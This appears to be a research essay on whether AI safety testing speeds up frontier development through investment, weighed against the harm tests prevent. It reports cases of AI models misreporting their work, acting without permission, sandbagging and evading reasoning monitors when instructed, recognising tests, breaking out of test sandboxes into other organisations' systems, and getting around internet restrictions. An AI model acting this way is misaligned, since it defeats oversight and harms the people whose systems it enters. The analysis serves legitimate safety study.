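Extra capital could have a larger effect later than the examples of 10% more computing power suggest. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which the growth of its computing power slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, their model predicts that AI will reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. These dates rest on the older and slower trend in time horizons, but they imply that enough funding to prevent the slowdown would bring powerful AI forward by years.

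Long contracts also weaken the effect of later bad news. If a test in 2028 reveals a serious danger, Anthropic can stop training, but it will still owe the money and have a strong reason to use the chips.

### Which funders might react to a safety report

The funders who matter most are those close to changing their minds about whether to invest. Big technology companies probably react least to safety reports because they can fund AI from their own earnings.

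Google has also promised Anthropic up to $20 billion more, and Amazon up to $15 billion more. Hindustan Times reports that Google's promise depends on performance targets and Amazon's on other conditions. A bad safety result might affect this money if it reduced Anthropic's sales. But both companies also sell Anthropic computing power, so they would lose a large customer if Anthropic ran short of cash.

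Even the richest companies now need some outside money. Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares in October 2026, according to Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. But most of Meta's revenue comes from advertising, so a report on one of its models would be a small part of what a share buyer considered.

Lenders who would lose more if an AI company failed have more reason to read its safety reports. In October, banks were preparing a $60 billion loan package for chips that Anthropic and other companies would use. The investment firm Blackstone was leading the $18 billion junior part, whose lenders would lose money first if an AI company failed, because they are repaid only after the lenders of the other $42 billion. In the deals that Broadcom guarantees, lenders can rely on Broadcom's credit and may hardly need to think about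 Anthropic's models.

Anthropic depends on investors less than its spending suggests. Mowshowitz puts its cash flow in the first half of 2026 at positive $3.9 billion. The company could also borrow up to $77 billion more from Amazon, Broadcom and Google through convertible notes, and it had a $15 billion credit line from banks. The notes and credit line total $92 billion, more than the $81.3 billion it raised from the public. If the public had not invested, Anthropic could have borrowed the money instead, provided it met the lenders' conditions.

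OpenAI probably depends more on new investment than Anthropic does. According to Epoch AI, it committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that OpenAI's losses grew while Anthropic made a small operating profit in the second quarter. Because OpenAI is spending this much at a loss, it has to keep finding investors. The $122 billion round it announced in March gives it some time, so one disappointing round would probably reduce the computing capacity it can order for later years before it affected the models it is training now.

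## What the tests themselves achieve

Faster development would be less worrying if safety tests prevented a lot of harm. Tests can prevent harm only by changing what developers, governments or users do. In 2026 Anthropic changed its plans after testing a model, and OpenAI did so twice. These decisions are the best evidence of what testing contributes.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The main reason, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), was that in tests the model found and exploited, without human help, zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave access, for defensive use only, to a small number of organisations that maintain important software. They could then repair flaws before criminals had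 an equally good tool.

No rule forced Anthropic to restrict the model, and the company notes that its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, did not require it. Managers might have learned about the model's hacking ability without formal tests, because staff had been using an early version since 24 February. But people who use a model for ordinary work rarely ask it to attack an operating system, so someone probably had to look for this ability deliberately. Anthropic has also told investors that the restriction may have reduced its revenue, which makes it less likely that the company would have restricted the model anyway. It attributes the decision "largely" to the hacking ability, so other reasons may have contributed.

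The restriction gave defenders a few months' head start. By September OpenAI had a model that it described in similar terms. Anthropic later released another powerful model, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards it admitted were stricter than ideal. CyberScoop reports that they sometimes block harmless requests, so the caution also inconveniences honest users.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a rule for this situation. A model reaches the framework's "Critical" threshold for hacking if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. A model at this level needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

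On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the threshold. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development, as its framework required (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it attack a well-protected browser, and it built an attack that could run commands on a computer when the browser opened a file.

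OpenAI released Astra in September but gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities, with wider access for defenders to follow. It also trained the model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. OpenAI therefore also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky.

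The link between test and decision is clearest in this case, because the result triggered a rule OpenAI had already adopted. Some of the extra security would have come anyway. OpenAI had been strengthening its safeguards against hacking since February, and it had paused some training for two weeks because its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The main effects of testing Astra were therefore the limits on access and part of the delay. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a frontier developer publicly slowed a model specifically because of its hacking abilities.

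Testing also had a small benefit that did not depend on the release decision. OpenAI began reporting the two previously unknown flaws to the software's maintainers so they could fix them.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after behaviour evaluations showed that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The model was better at finishing difficult tasks without help, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it did not quite meet the company's standard, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. OpenAI announced the decision one day before its annual developer conference, where it has often launched products.

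Without the tests, OpenAI would probably have released the model. An agent that falsely reports a task as finished can fool a user who doesn't check the work, so complaints might have taken weeks to build up. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to act on the results, since businesses don't want such an agent. The tests still deserve credit, because OpenAI needed the information whatever its motive.

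The benefit was probably modest, however, because the delay was short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The tests prevented only the additional harm that the worse model would have caused in the meantime. The replacement also showed the same fault in OpenAI's own tests, where it was more likely than the original Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

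### Worrying results that did not stop a release

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes other unwelcome findings from OpenAI's report on the new models. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested than the original Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI released the model anyway, but after finding that the new models had become easier to jailbreak, it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Mowshowitz considers the jailbreak problem partly fixed.

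OpenAI had already accepted a similar result in September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the original Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI released the model that day, arguing that it had evaded monitoring when instructed to and was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. It also added monitoring whenever customers' agents use tools.

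Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers weaken future tests when they publish alarming results and then release the model anyway. Testers rarely recommend whether a model should be released, and people get used to doing nothing about alarming results. If a government later proposed to block models that fail a test, opponents could point out that testers had worried about OpenAI's early reasoning model o1, that the company released it anyway, and that no disaster followed.

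Leicht sees two ways to interpret the alarming results. If current models are seriously dangerous, testers should be publicly demanding that companies stop. If the results are warnings about later models, as Leicht believes, then dramatic language about current ones reduces the credibility testers will need later. Leicht proposes that each evaluation lead to a clear recommendation, from no release to unrestricted release. Testers, or someone who combines their results, should also state whether the concern is about this model or about where the technology is heading.

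Test results sometimes stop or restrict a release, as they did in 2026. Leicht's concern remains, though, because the developer decided each time which results mattered. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model was dishonest about its work, then released GPT-6.2 Astra with a fault that sounds similar. The newer model may have been much better in ways that justified the release, but outsiders cannot easily check this.

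When a test correctly finds that a risk is small, the developer should take no action and go ahead. Leicht's objection applies to results that alarm the public but have no agreed consequence. OpenAI's Critical threshold shows how a developer can set a consequence in advance.

### What governments have done with the results

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) expect test results to help governments coordinate. Officials who disagree about AI can refer to the same evidence when they debate safety requirements or the pace of development. Some of this testing already happens. Anthropic gave government organisations access to Mythos Preview so they could test it for dangers including hacking and loss of human control. It also ran tests for a compliance framework that covers large-scale harm, such as a single incident that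 kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage.

The effect of tests on laws is harder to find. None of the European and American laws described earlier sets a score that a model must reach before release. The nonbinding White House accord came after a summer in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. METR's testimony to the US Senate also concerned a real attack. Tests may have prepared officials to take these incidents seriously, but the incidents were the more obvious reason to act.

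Leicht suggests why a test result alone rarely persuades politicians. When a model schemes against its users in a staged situation, people who already worry about AI conclude that it can scheme, while sceptics object that the testers set it up to do so. Both descriptions are accurate, and Leicht thinks this makes it hard to agree on a legal limit. Leicht would like testers to emphasise more how often a model misbehaves when nobody has pushed it to.

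### Why a pass proves less than a failure

A test can show that a model is able to break into a practice network, but a failed attempt doesn't show that it can't, because the testers may not have found the best way to use it. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from 2024, in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one type of flaw in a standard test. When other researchers gave the same model better scaffolding, it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. A developer that had taken the first score as the model's limit would have prepared for much weaker attacks than the model could carry out.

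Another problem with behaviour evaluations is that a model may recognise them. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a honeypot, a test that gives a model a chance to misbehave and records whether it does. It set very hard hacking tasks, and models could try to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving them. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol on what appears to be the same test.

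Either figure suggests a big improvement, but Mowshowitz describes Astra as already highly aware of evaluations. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a honeypot can show that a model misbehaves but cannot prove that it won't, because a capable model may behave well only when it suspects a trap. OpenAI has somewhat better evidence from a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, which resembled ordinary work and so probably gave Astra less reason to suspect a test. In that simulation, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

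Some outside testers have had only days to study a new model before its release, when they used to have weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Several groups may share one connection to the model and quickly reach its usage limit. Testers are in a weak position to demand more time because they depend on developers' goodwill. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that access is voluntary, so testers "have to stay on their good side".

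Harder tests are also expensive. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, received a request for a tougher version of a popular hacking test, based on serious unpublished flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the company would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, a set of 20 flaws, the number in OpenAI's internal test, would cost $1–2 million.

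Testers need harder tests because many of the old ones are now too easy for the best models, as METR found with its time-horizon tasks. Anthropic had the same problem with Mythos Preview, which did so well on many of the tests with objective scores that Anthropic had to rely more on performance trends and its own staff's impressions. The company described the trends as very noisy and the impressions as subjective.

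Late in its testing, Anthropic also discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities and relying too much on monitoring the model's reasoning. It still concluded that the model could not yet dramatically speed up AI research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

### Thresholds that a company can change

A test result restrains a developer most reliably if the developer has promised in advance how it will respond. But a company can change a voluntary promise. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

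Before the change, an outsider could expect a bad enough test result to stop Anthropic until it had better protections. Under the new policy, the company may continue because a rival is close behind. The argument for this is that if the most careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead. But every developer can make that argument when the race is close, which is also when developers are most tempted to skimp on safety.

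The new policy also relies more on judgment. Under earlier versions, Anthropic had to decide whether each model required a fixed level of protection. It now must publish its overall assessment of the risk, although it must still state whether a model has crossed certain thresholds. An overall assessment can cover dangers that a checklist omits, but outsiders will find it harder to show that the company has broken its promise.

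Even a fixed threshold needs interpretation. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that could significantly help skilled teams create new biological or chemical weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic acknowledges that, read very literally, the wording already covers Mythos Preview and many other models, because they make such teams more productive in general. It interprets the threshold as requiring help comparable to continuous access to a world-leading expert, and says it will probably revise the text. This reading is sensible, since a threshold that most models cross would be useless. However, Anthropic gave this interpretation in the same document in which it announced that the model had not reached the threshold.

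Anthropic remained cautious after dropping the pledge. It restricted Mythos Preview two months later and delayed training its next model in November. But companies that rely on their own judgment can respond differently to the same kind of danger. In August, OpenAI paused some of its work only days after Anthropic had insisted its own safety measures were solid enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

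### False assurance

A passing test result can make customers, like investors, more confident than the evidence justifies. They may then give the model more access or stop checking its work, which can leave them worse off than if nobody had run the test.

Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 1 of every 1,000 tasks. A test of 100 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding no mistake. Before the test, a company gives the agent 1,000 tasks a month and has employees check the results, so they catch the one serious mistake it makes in a typical month. After the agent passes, the company gives it 20,000 tasks a month and stops checking. It can now expect 20 serious mistakes a month. The company might be right to use the agent more, because the other 19,980 tasks may be worth a lot, but it is wrong to stop checking on the basis of such a short test.

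According to *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), passing a safety test can justify confidence in a model only if three assumptions hold. The testers must have thought of every important way the model could cause harm. A model that fails the test tasks must also be unable to do the more dangerous real ones. And the testers must have brought out the model's full abilities. If each assumption independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 51%.

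Barnett and Thiergart think testers might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, if the testers are better than criminals at finding dangerous uses. They don't know how anyone could justify them for a model acting on its own, which may find methods that no human would think of. They want regulators to make developers publish and defend their assumptions, and to halt development if the defence is inadequate. Publishing the assumptions would let others see how a passing result could be wrong.

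Anthropic's testing of Mythos Preview shows how quickly a pass can become outdated. The company was worried enough about the early version to test its behaviour for 24 hours before many employees could use it, which it had never done before. The model passed, but Anthropic later reported several problematic actions by early internal versions and said it had found some problems in its own safety processes only after using the model. One day was not enough to find everything, though the review may still have been worthwhile because a much worse model could have failed it.

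### Harm caused by testing

To measure a dangerous ability, testers have to let the model use it, often with some safeguards switched off. In July 2026 OpenAI gave its agents a hacking test that they were supposed to complete in isolation. Hundreds of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with the test. OpenAI did not find out for a week, according to Fortune (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took part, along with an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

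OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported incidents in which test versions of their models got into other organisations' systems, according to Bloomberg. Mint reports that OpenAI's agents also gained access to websites of the Australian government and the United Nations, though with less extensive methods. Many of the known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never intended to release.

It is fair to count at least part of this damage against testing. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, so an ordinary customer's agent would probably not have carried it out. But the model would have had the same abilities without the tests, and OpenAI's own staff might have set off a similar attack in other work.

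The attack also led to better precautions. OpenAI built its honeypot test from the same hacking tasks, isolated its test systems more thoroughly and monitored its agents more closely. In September an agent in training got around the company's internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. The new monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, whereas the July attack had gone unnoticed for a week. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

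OpenAI says that securing the systems in which it trains and tests models involves "great cost and delays to frontier research". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that testers should examine models during training, because a dangerous model can do harm before its release. Earlier testing would catch some problems sooner, but the models tested would have fewer safeguards. Chan thinks tighter isolation will help but won't solve the problem, because it is hard for people to build a secure container for something much smarter than they are.

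### How large is the benefit?

Nobody has measured how much harm safety tests have prevented. An estimate has to start from the decisions they changed:

direct benefit of a test = chance that it changed the decision × harm that the change prevented

Suppose unrestricted access to a new model would lead to $5 billion of hacking damage before rivals release something similar. Restricting access prevents 60% of this, and there is a 50% chance that the developer would have restricted access without the test. The benefit of the test is then $1.5 billion. If instead the damage would have been $1 billion, the restriction prevents 30% of it, and the developer had an 80% chance of restricting access anyway, the benefit is only $60 million. Both sets of assumptions are plausible for a case like Mythos Preview, and the resulting estimates differ by a factor of 25. Any damage the tests themselves cause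 must be subtracted from the benefit.

The number of decisions that safety tests change is also uncertain, because companies have a reason to publicise cautious decisions but little reason to reveal when managers overruled a warning. Many useful changes never make the news. OpenAI now requires models like Astra to pass a behaviour evaluation before its own staff can use them, and it adjusted GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals after a bad result. If developers make such corrections to every model, the corrections may prevent more harm than postponing a few releases does.

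Preventing rare disasters could matter more than all of this. A test that led a developer to reduce the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point would prevent $1 billion of harm on average. But nobody can observe a change that small, and tests are least reliable for the autonomous models that might cause such a catastrophe. Any very large estimate of the benefit of testing therefore probably depends on a judgment about disasters that have never happened. Developers could make the rest of the estimate more reliable by recording, before each test, what they plan to do with the model if it finds no problems.

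## Comparing the speed-up with the direct benefit

A safety test can lead a developer to fix a dangerous model, but it can also attract investment that brings the next model sooner. One way to compare these effects is to estimate how much each changes the probability of a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of human control over AI.

### Putting both effects in one unit

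The risk that testing adds by speeding up development is

added risk = k × e × T × v

In this formula, k is the percentage by which testing raises frontier investment, and e is the elasticity of pace. T is the number of months left before AI can cause a catastrophe, and v is how much the risk rises for each month of preparation lost.

The formula for the direct benefit has the same form as before, but now measures risk:

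removed risk = q × d

where q is the chance that testing changes an important decision, and d is how much the risk falls if it does.

Suppose testing raises investment by 2% and the elasticity is 0.3. Development then runs 0.6% faster, which saves 0.216 months, or about six and a half days, over 36 months. If each lost month adds half a percentage point of risk, testing adds 0.108 points. If a better decision would cut the chance of catastrophe by 5 points, from 20% to 15%, testing breaks even when it has about a 2.2% chance of bringing about that decision (0.108 ÷ 5).

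These numbers are only illustrative. With the same figures, Christiano's guess that the benefits are 5 to 10 times the harm would mean testing has an 11% to 22% chance of changing the decision.

### When the answer reverses

The table shows how likely testing must be to change the decision in order to break even, if d stays at 5 points, e at 0.3 and T at 36 months.

| Rise in investment | 0.1 points of risk per lost month | 0.5 points | 2 points |
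|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| 2% | 0.4% | 2.2% | 8.6% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 11% | 43% |
| 30% | 6.5% | 32% | 130% |

Testing cannot break even in the bottom right-hand case, because it would need a more than 100% chance of changing the decision. Someone who thinks that chance is 5% should support testing in the original example. She should oppose it if testing raises investment by more than about 4.6%, or if each lost month adds more than about 1.2 points of risk.

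The amount of risk a decision would remove matters just as much. In the original example, if the best decision a test could prompt would remove only 0.1 points of risk, testing would do more harm than good even if it always prompted that decision. But tests inform many decisions. Ten decisions worth 0.1 points each, with a 20% chance of changing each one, would remove 0.2 points on average, almost twice the added risk.

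The example also assumes that the extra money speeds up development from the first month. Much of the money Anthropic raised in 2026 will pay for chips that arrive in 2028 or later. If new investment has no effect for two years, it speeds up development only in the last 12 of the 36 months, and the break-even chance falls from 2.2% to 0.7%.

### What is known about each input

The elasticity has the best evidence. It was 0.4 to 0.9 in the earlier examples for a year when 10% more computing power arrives, and about 0.2 when chips are scarce. The assumptions in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a working paper that models a race between three developers, also imply an elasticity of 0.3. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends 18 months later, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. If all three developers increase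 the share of their computing power used for research from 50% to 51%, a 2% increase, the race ends 0.11 months, or 0.6%, sooner.

Nobody has measured how testing affects investment. Investors' behaviour so far is consistent with a small rise, a small fall or no effect. Estimates of the number of months left depend on forecasts about which experts disagree.

The risk that each lost month adds is a guess, but in Gan's model it varies with the chance that the race ends in catastrophe. In the main case that chance is 75%, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and one month of delay would lower it by about 2.2 percentage points. In a milder case, with a 25% chance of catastrophe, a month of delay would lower it by about 1.3 points. Using these values in the original example would raise the break-even chance from 2.2% to about 9% in the main case and 6%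 in the milder one. But these estimates apply to months in the middle of a dangerous race. A month lost earlier may matter less, as Christiano also assumed.

Testing changed decisions at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. But none of those decisions plausibly lowered catastrophic risk by 5 points, so they are little evidence of how likely testing is to change a decision that important. The value of d is also a guess.

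A successful safety measure may remove less risk than it appears to, because developers may respond by going faster. Gan considers what would happen if safety research became 25% more productive. If developers kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But better safety research lets each developer take more risk, so all three speed up, and the chance falls only to 66%. In the cases Gan examines, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the gain. If it cancelled the same share of the 5-point improvement in the original example, testing would need about a 3% chance of success to break even.

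The formula also leaves out accidents during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

### If faster development reduces harm

Some people think that faster development makes a catastrophe less likely. They may want a careful company or a democratic country to build the most powerful AI before a careless or hostile rival does, or they may expect advanced AI to prevent other disasters, such as pandemics. For them, v is negative. If each month gained removes half a point of risk, the extra investment in the original example removes 0.108 points, so testing reduces risk both directly and by speeding up development.

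Delay can also be dangerous, because people are exposed for longer to models that are already dangerous. In Gan's main case, the benefit of an extra month of safety research outweighs the risk from this exposure by about four to one. If the race takes nine months instead of 18, the ratio is less than two to one. Delay would only add risk if safety researchers learned nothing during it.

The sign of k can also change, because testing slows development if alarming results frighten investors away. People who think faster development is dangerous will count the slowdown as a further benefit of testing, while people who think it is safer will count the slowdown as a drawback.

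The probability of catastrophe also doesn't measure everything people care about. Faster development may bring new medicines sooner, and a person who gives this a lot of weight could accept some added risk. She would have to decide how many lives saved by earlier treatments would justify a given rise in the chance of catastrophe.

### How rivals respond to what they learn

The cost formula includes only changes in speed. Published results can also affect how careful developers are, because they show each company how close its rivals are.

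Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) studied this with a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The chance of catastrophe is 1 minus the winner's precautions. Taking fewer precautions therefore makes a team more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a catastrophe if it does.

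Their formulas give the following chances of catastrophe for two teams. Skill matters more when it varies more, because precautions then reduce a team's likely score by a smaller proportion.

| How a team sees a rival's success | Range of skill | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As bad as a catastrophe | 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
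| As bad as a catastrophe | 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Half as bad | 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Half as bad | 0 to 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI researchers were close to that state because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers now test their own models constantly, so the realistic choice is between the last two columns.

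When a team knows only its own skill, it takes large risks only if it is weak. The winner is therefore reckless only if both teams are weak. When both teams know everything, the stronger team cuts corners whenever the other is close behind, even if both are highly skilled. Public information is more dangerous when skill varies widely, as the second and fourth rows show, and safer in the third row, where skill varies less and the teams are less hostile.

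The model assumes that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this with

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead))

where the lead is the difference between the two scores and m measures how decisive the race is. With a lead of half a point, a state wins 62% of the time if m is 1 and 99% of the time if m is 10. In the first case luck still matters a lot, so a state gains little by cutting precautions to get slightly ahead.

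When states reveal their capabilities, those that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close may cut precautions drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect is larger only if the race is highly decisive. Otherwise secrecy is usually more dangerous than disclosure, partly because a state may wrongly believe it is behind. During the Second World War, for example, the United States rushed to build an atomic bomb without knowing how little progress Germany had made.

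The race to build frontier AI may be less decisive than *Racing to the Precipice* assumes. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that leading AI developers regularly published capability results and still invested significantly in safety. In Gan's main case, a developer a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the commercial prize, compared with 33% if all three are level. But Gan chose the 55% figure to fit an assumed pace of development rather than measuring it.

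People who learn that they are behind may also respond less calmly than the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between safe development and a faster but riskier kind, and falling behind led them to choose the riskier kind. If managers react the same way, a public ranking could make trailing developers more reckless. Emery-Xu and colleagues, by contrast, would expect those far behind to compete less.

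Developers that would all prefer to slow down also need to know whether their rivals are doing so. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can either race or keep pace with safety research. A disaster ends both companies' profits. If progress stays hidden until a company releases a model, either company can race secretly and build a lead before its rival responds.

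Suppose that developing at full speed makes a company's profit grow by 60% a year, and that a rival developing at full speed reduces that growth by 40 percentage points. Safety research advances half as fast as capabilities can, and both companies discount future profits by 30% a year. If racing ahead of safety research carries a 12% yearly risk of disaster, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that the companies can sustain a slowdown only if each sees the other's progress within about six months. At a 20% risk, they can tolerate a delay of nearly three years. Below 10%, they can't sustain a slowdown even if each sees the other's progress immediately, because racing is worth more to each company than a shared slowdown. At 30% or more, they can sustain a slowdown however long the delay, though they may still race if each expects the other to.

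Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, such as METR, could shorten the delay. An evaluator might only need to tell each company whether its rival was keeping to an agreed pace. That would support a slowdown without giving investors a new score to compare.

### Capability scores and behaviour findings

Public capability scores are the kind of result most likely to attract investment, and rivals can also learn from them how close the race is. The main benefit of publishing them is that governments and the public get an early warning. Publishing only the best score, without naming the model, would keep some of this benefit and reduce the pressure on developers.

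Publishing a score but not the methods behind it can intensify a race because it shows who is ahead without helping the others to catch up. Gan finds that developers would stop racing if they all published every capability finding immediately, because no developer could get ahead and each would bear the full risk that its own research created. Real developers, however, keep some research private and publish the rest late, and rivals abroad can read whatever they publish.

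Findings about behaviour are usually safer to publish. A report that a model lies about its work warns customers and shows other developers which fault to look for, but it does little to help investors forecast capabilities. If the report also describes a successful fix, rivals can copy it. For races where losing competitors can also cause accidents, Emery-Xu and colleagues recommend sharing safety knowledge with the most capable developer, because it otherwise has too little reason to invest in safety.

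A few behaviour findings are closer to capability scores. For example, if a model escapes from a secure computer during a test, the result shows both its tendency to escape and its hacking skill. Testers could publish that the model tends to escape and give the technical details only to people who can fix the security flaw.

### Confidential reports and what they cost

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers tell only governments how they train their models and what they plan to train next. Governments, independent experts and other developers would all receive safety evaluation results, incident reports and descriptions of safeguards, but developers would receive them only if they contributed their own. An incident report would describe the dangerous use of a model but leave out the model's design, training data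 and computing power.

The proposal would keep most results from investors, but rivals could still see the state of the race because developers would share evidence of dangerous capabilities such as hacking. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing companies' names from some reports, though they warn that readers may still be able to guess the company. Three of the ten authors worked at Google DeepMind, which would have to report under such a scheme.

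How well confidential reporting works depends heavily on the government that receives the report. The government needs staff who understand the results, legal power to act on them, computers that are hard for spies to hack, and independence from the industry. If it lacks any of these, a dangerous result may have no effect, and voters and journalists will not know to complain. Kolt and colleagues expect outside scrutiny to push careless developers to spend more on safety and copy better practices. Confidential reports would reduce that pressure.

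Secrecy may also fail to keep information from the people it is meant to exclude. The American atomic-bomb project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Investors and rival developers may likewise learn about a new AI model through private contacts, while the public dismisses rumours about it as hype because no credible source confirms them. In that case, secrecy removes much of the benefit of a test but prevents little of the extra investment.

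Suppose keeping results confidential cuts the rise in investment from 2% to 0.2%. With the other figures from the original example, this reduces the added risk by about 0.1 points. Confidentiality is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of changing the decision by less than about 1.9 percentage points. For example, a confidential report with a 3% chance of changing the decision is better than a public one with a 4% chance, but worse than one with a 6% chance.

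A duty to report can also discourage testing, because developers may avoid looking for bad results that could expose them to lawsuits. Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in the reporting scheme, while punishing those that report falsely. This protection would make thorough testing less legally risky for developers, but if it were too broad, victims might find it harder to win compensation.

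### Results tied to a binding rule

Test results restrain developers most when a rule fixes the response in advance, and such a rule has much more effect if it binds all developers instead of one. In Gan's main case, the three developers would do best by using very little computing power for research and taking 69 months over the period that they now complete in 18. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%. If only one developer slows down that much, its rivals slow down much less, and the chance falls to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction achieved when all three slow down.

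If the same proportion applied to the original example, a decision by all developers would remove 5 points of risk but a decision by one would remove only about 1.4. Tests that influence a single company would then need about an 8% chance of success to break even, compared with 2.2% for tests that trigger a common rule.

The White House accord requires no such response to bad results. It calls for audits but sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it to leave the race largely unchanged. Suppose audits led every developer to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%. In the model, developers also shift computing power from their customers to capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. With the same share for safety and a common limit on research, the chance falls to 4%.

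A common rule could raise or lower investment. Investors might pay more for a product that had passed a test everyone trusted, or less for one that a regulator could block. If the rule stopped every company whose model failed, investors would also worry less about losing ground to a rival while they waited for the result.

A common rule makes faulty tests more harmful, because a lenient test would approve dangerous models across the industry and an unreliable one would hold back safe ones. But a rule that works can be worthwhile even if it attracts a lot of investment. Using the figures in the original example, a 10% rise in investment would add 0.54 points of risk, which the rule would offset if it had an 11% chance of changing the decision.
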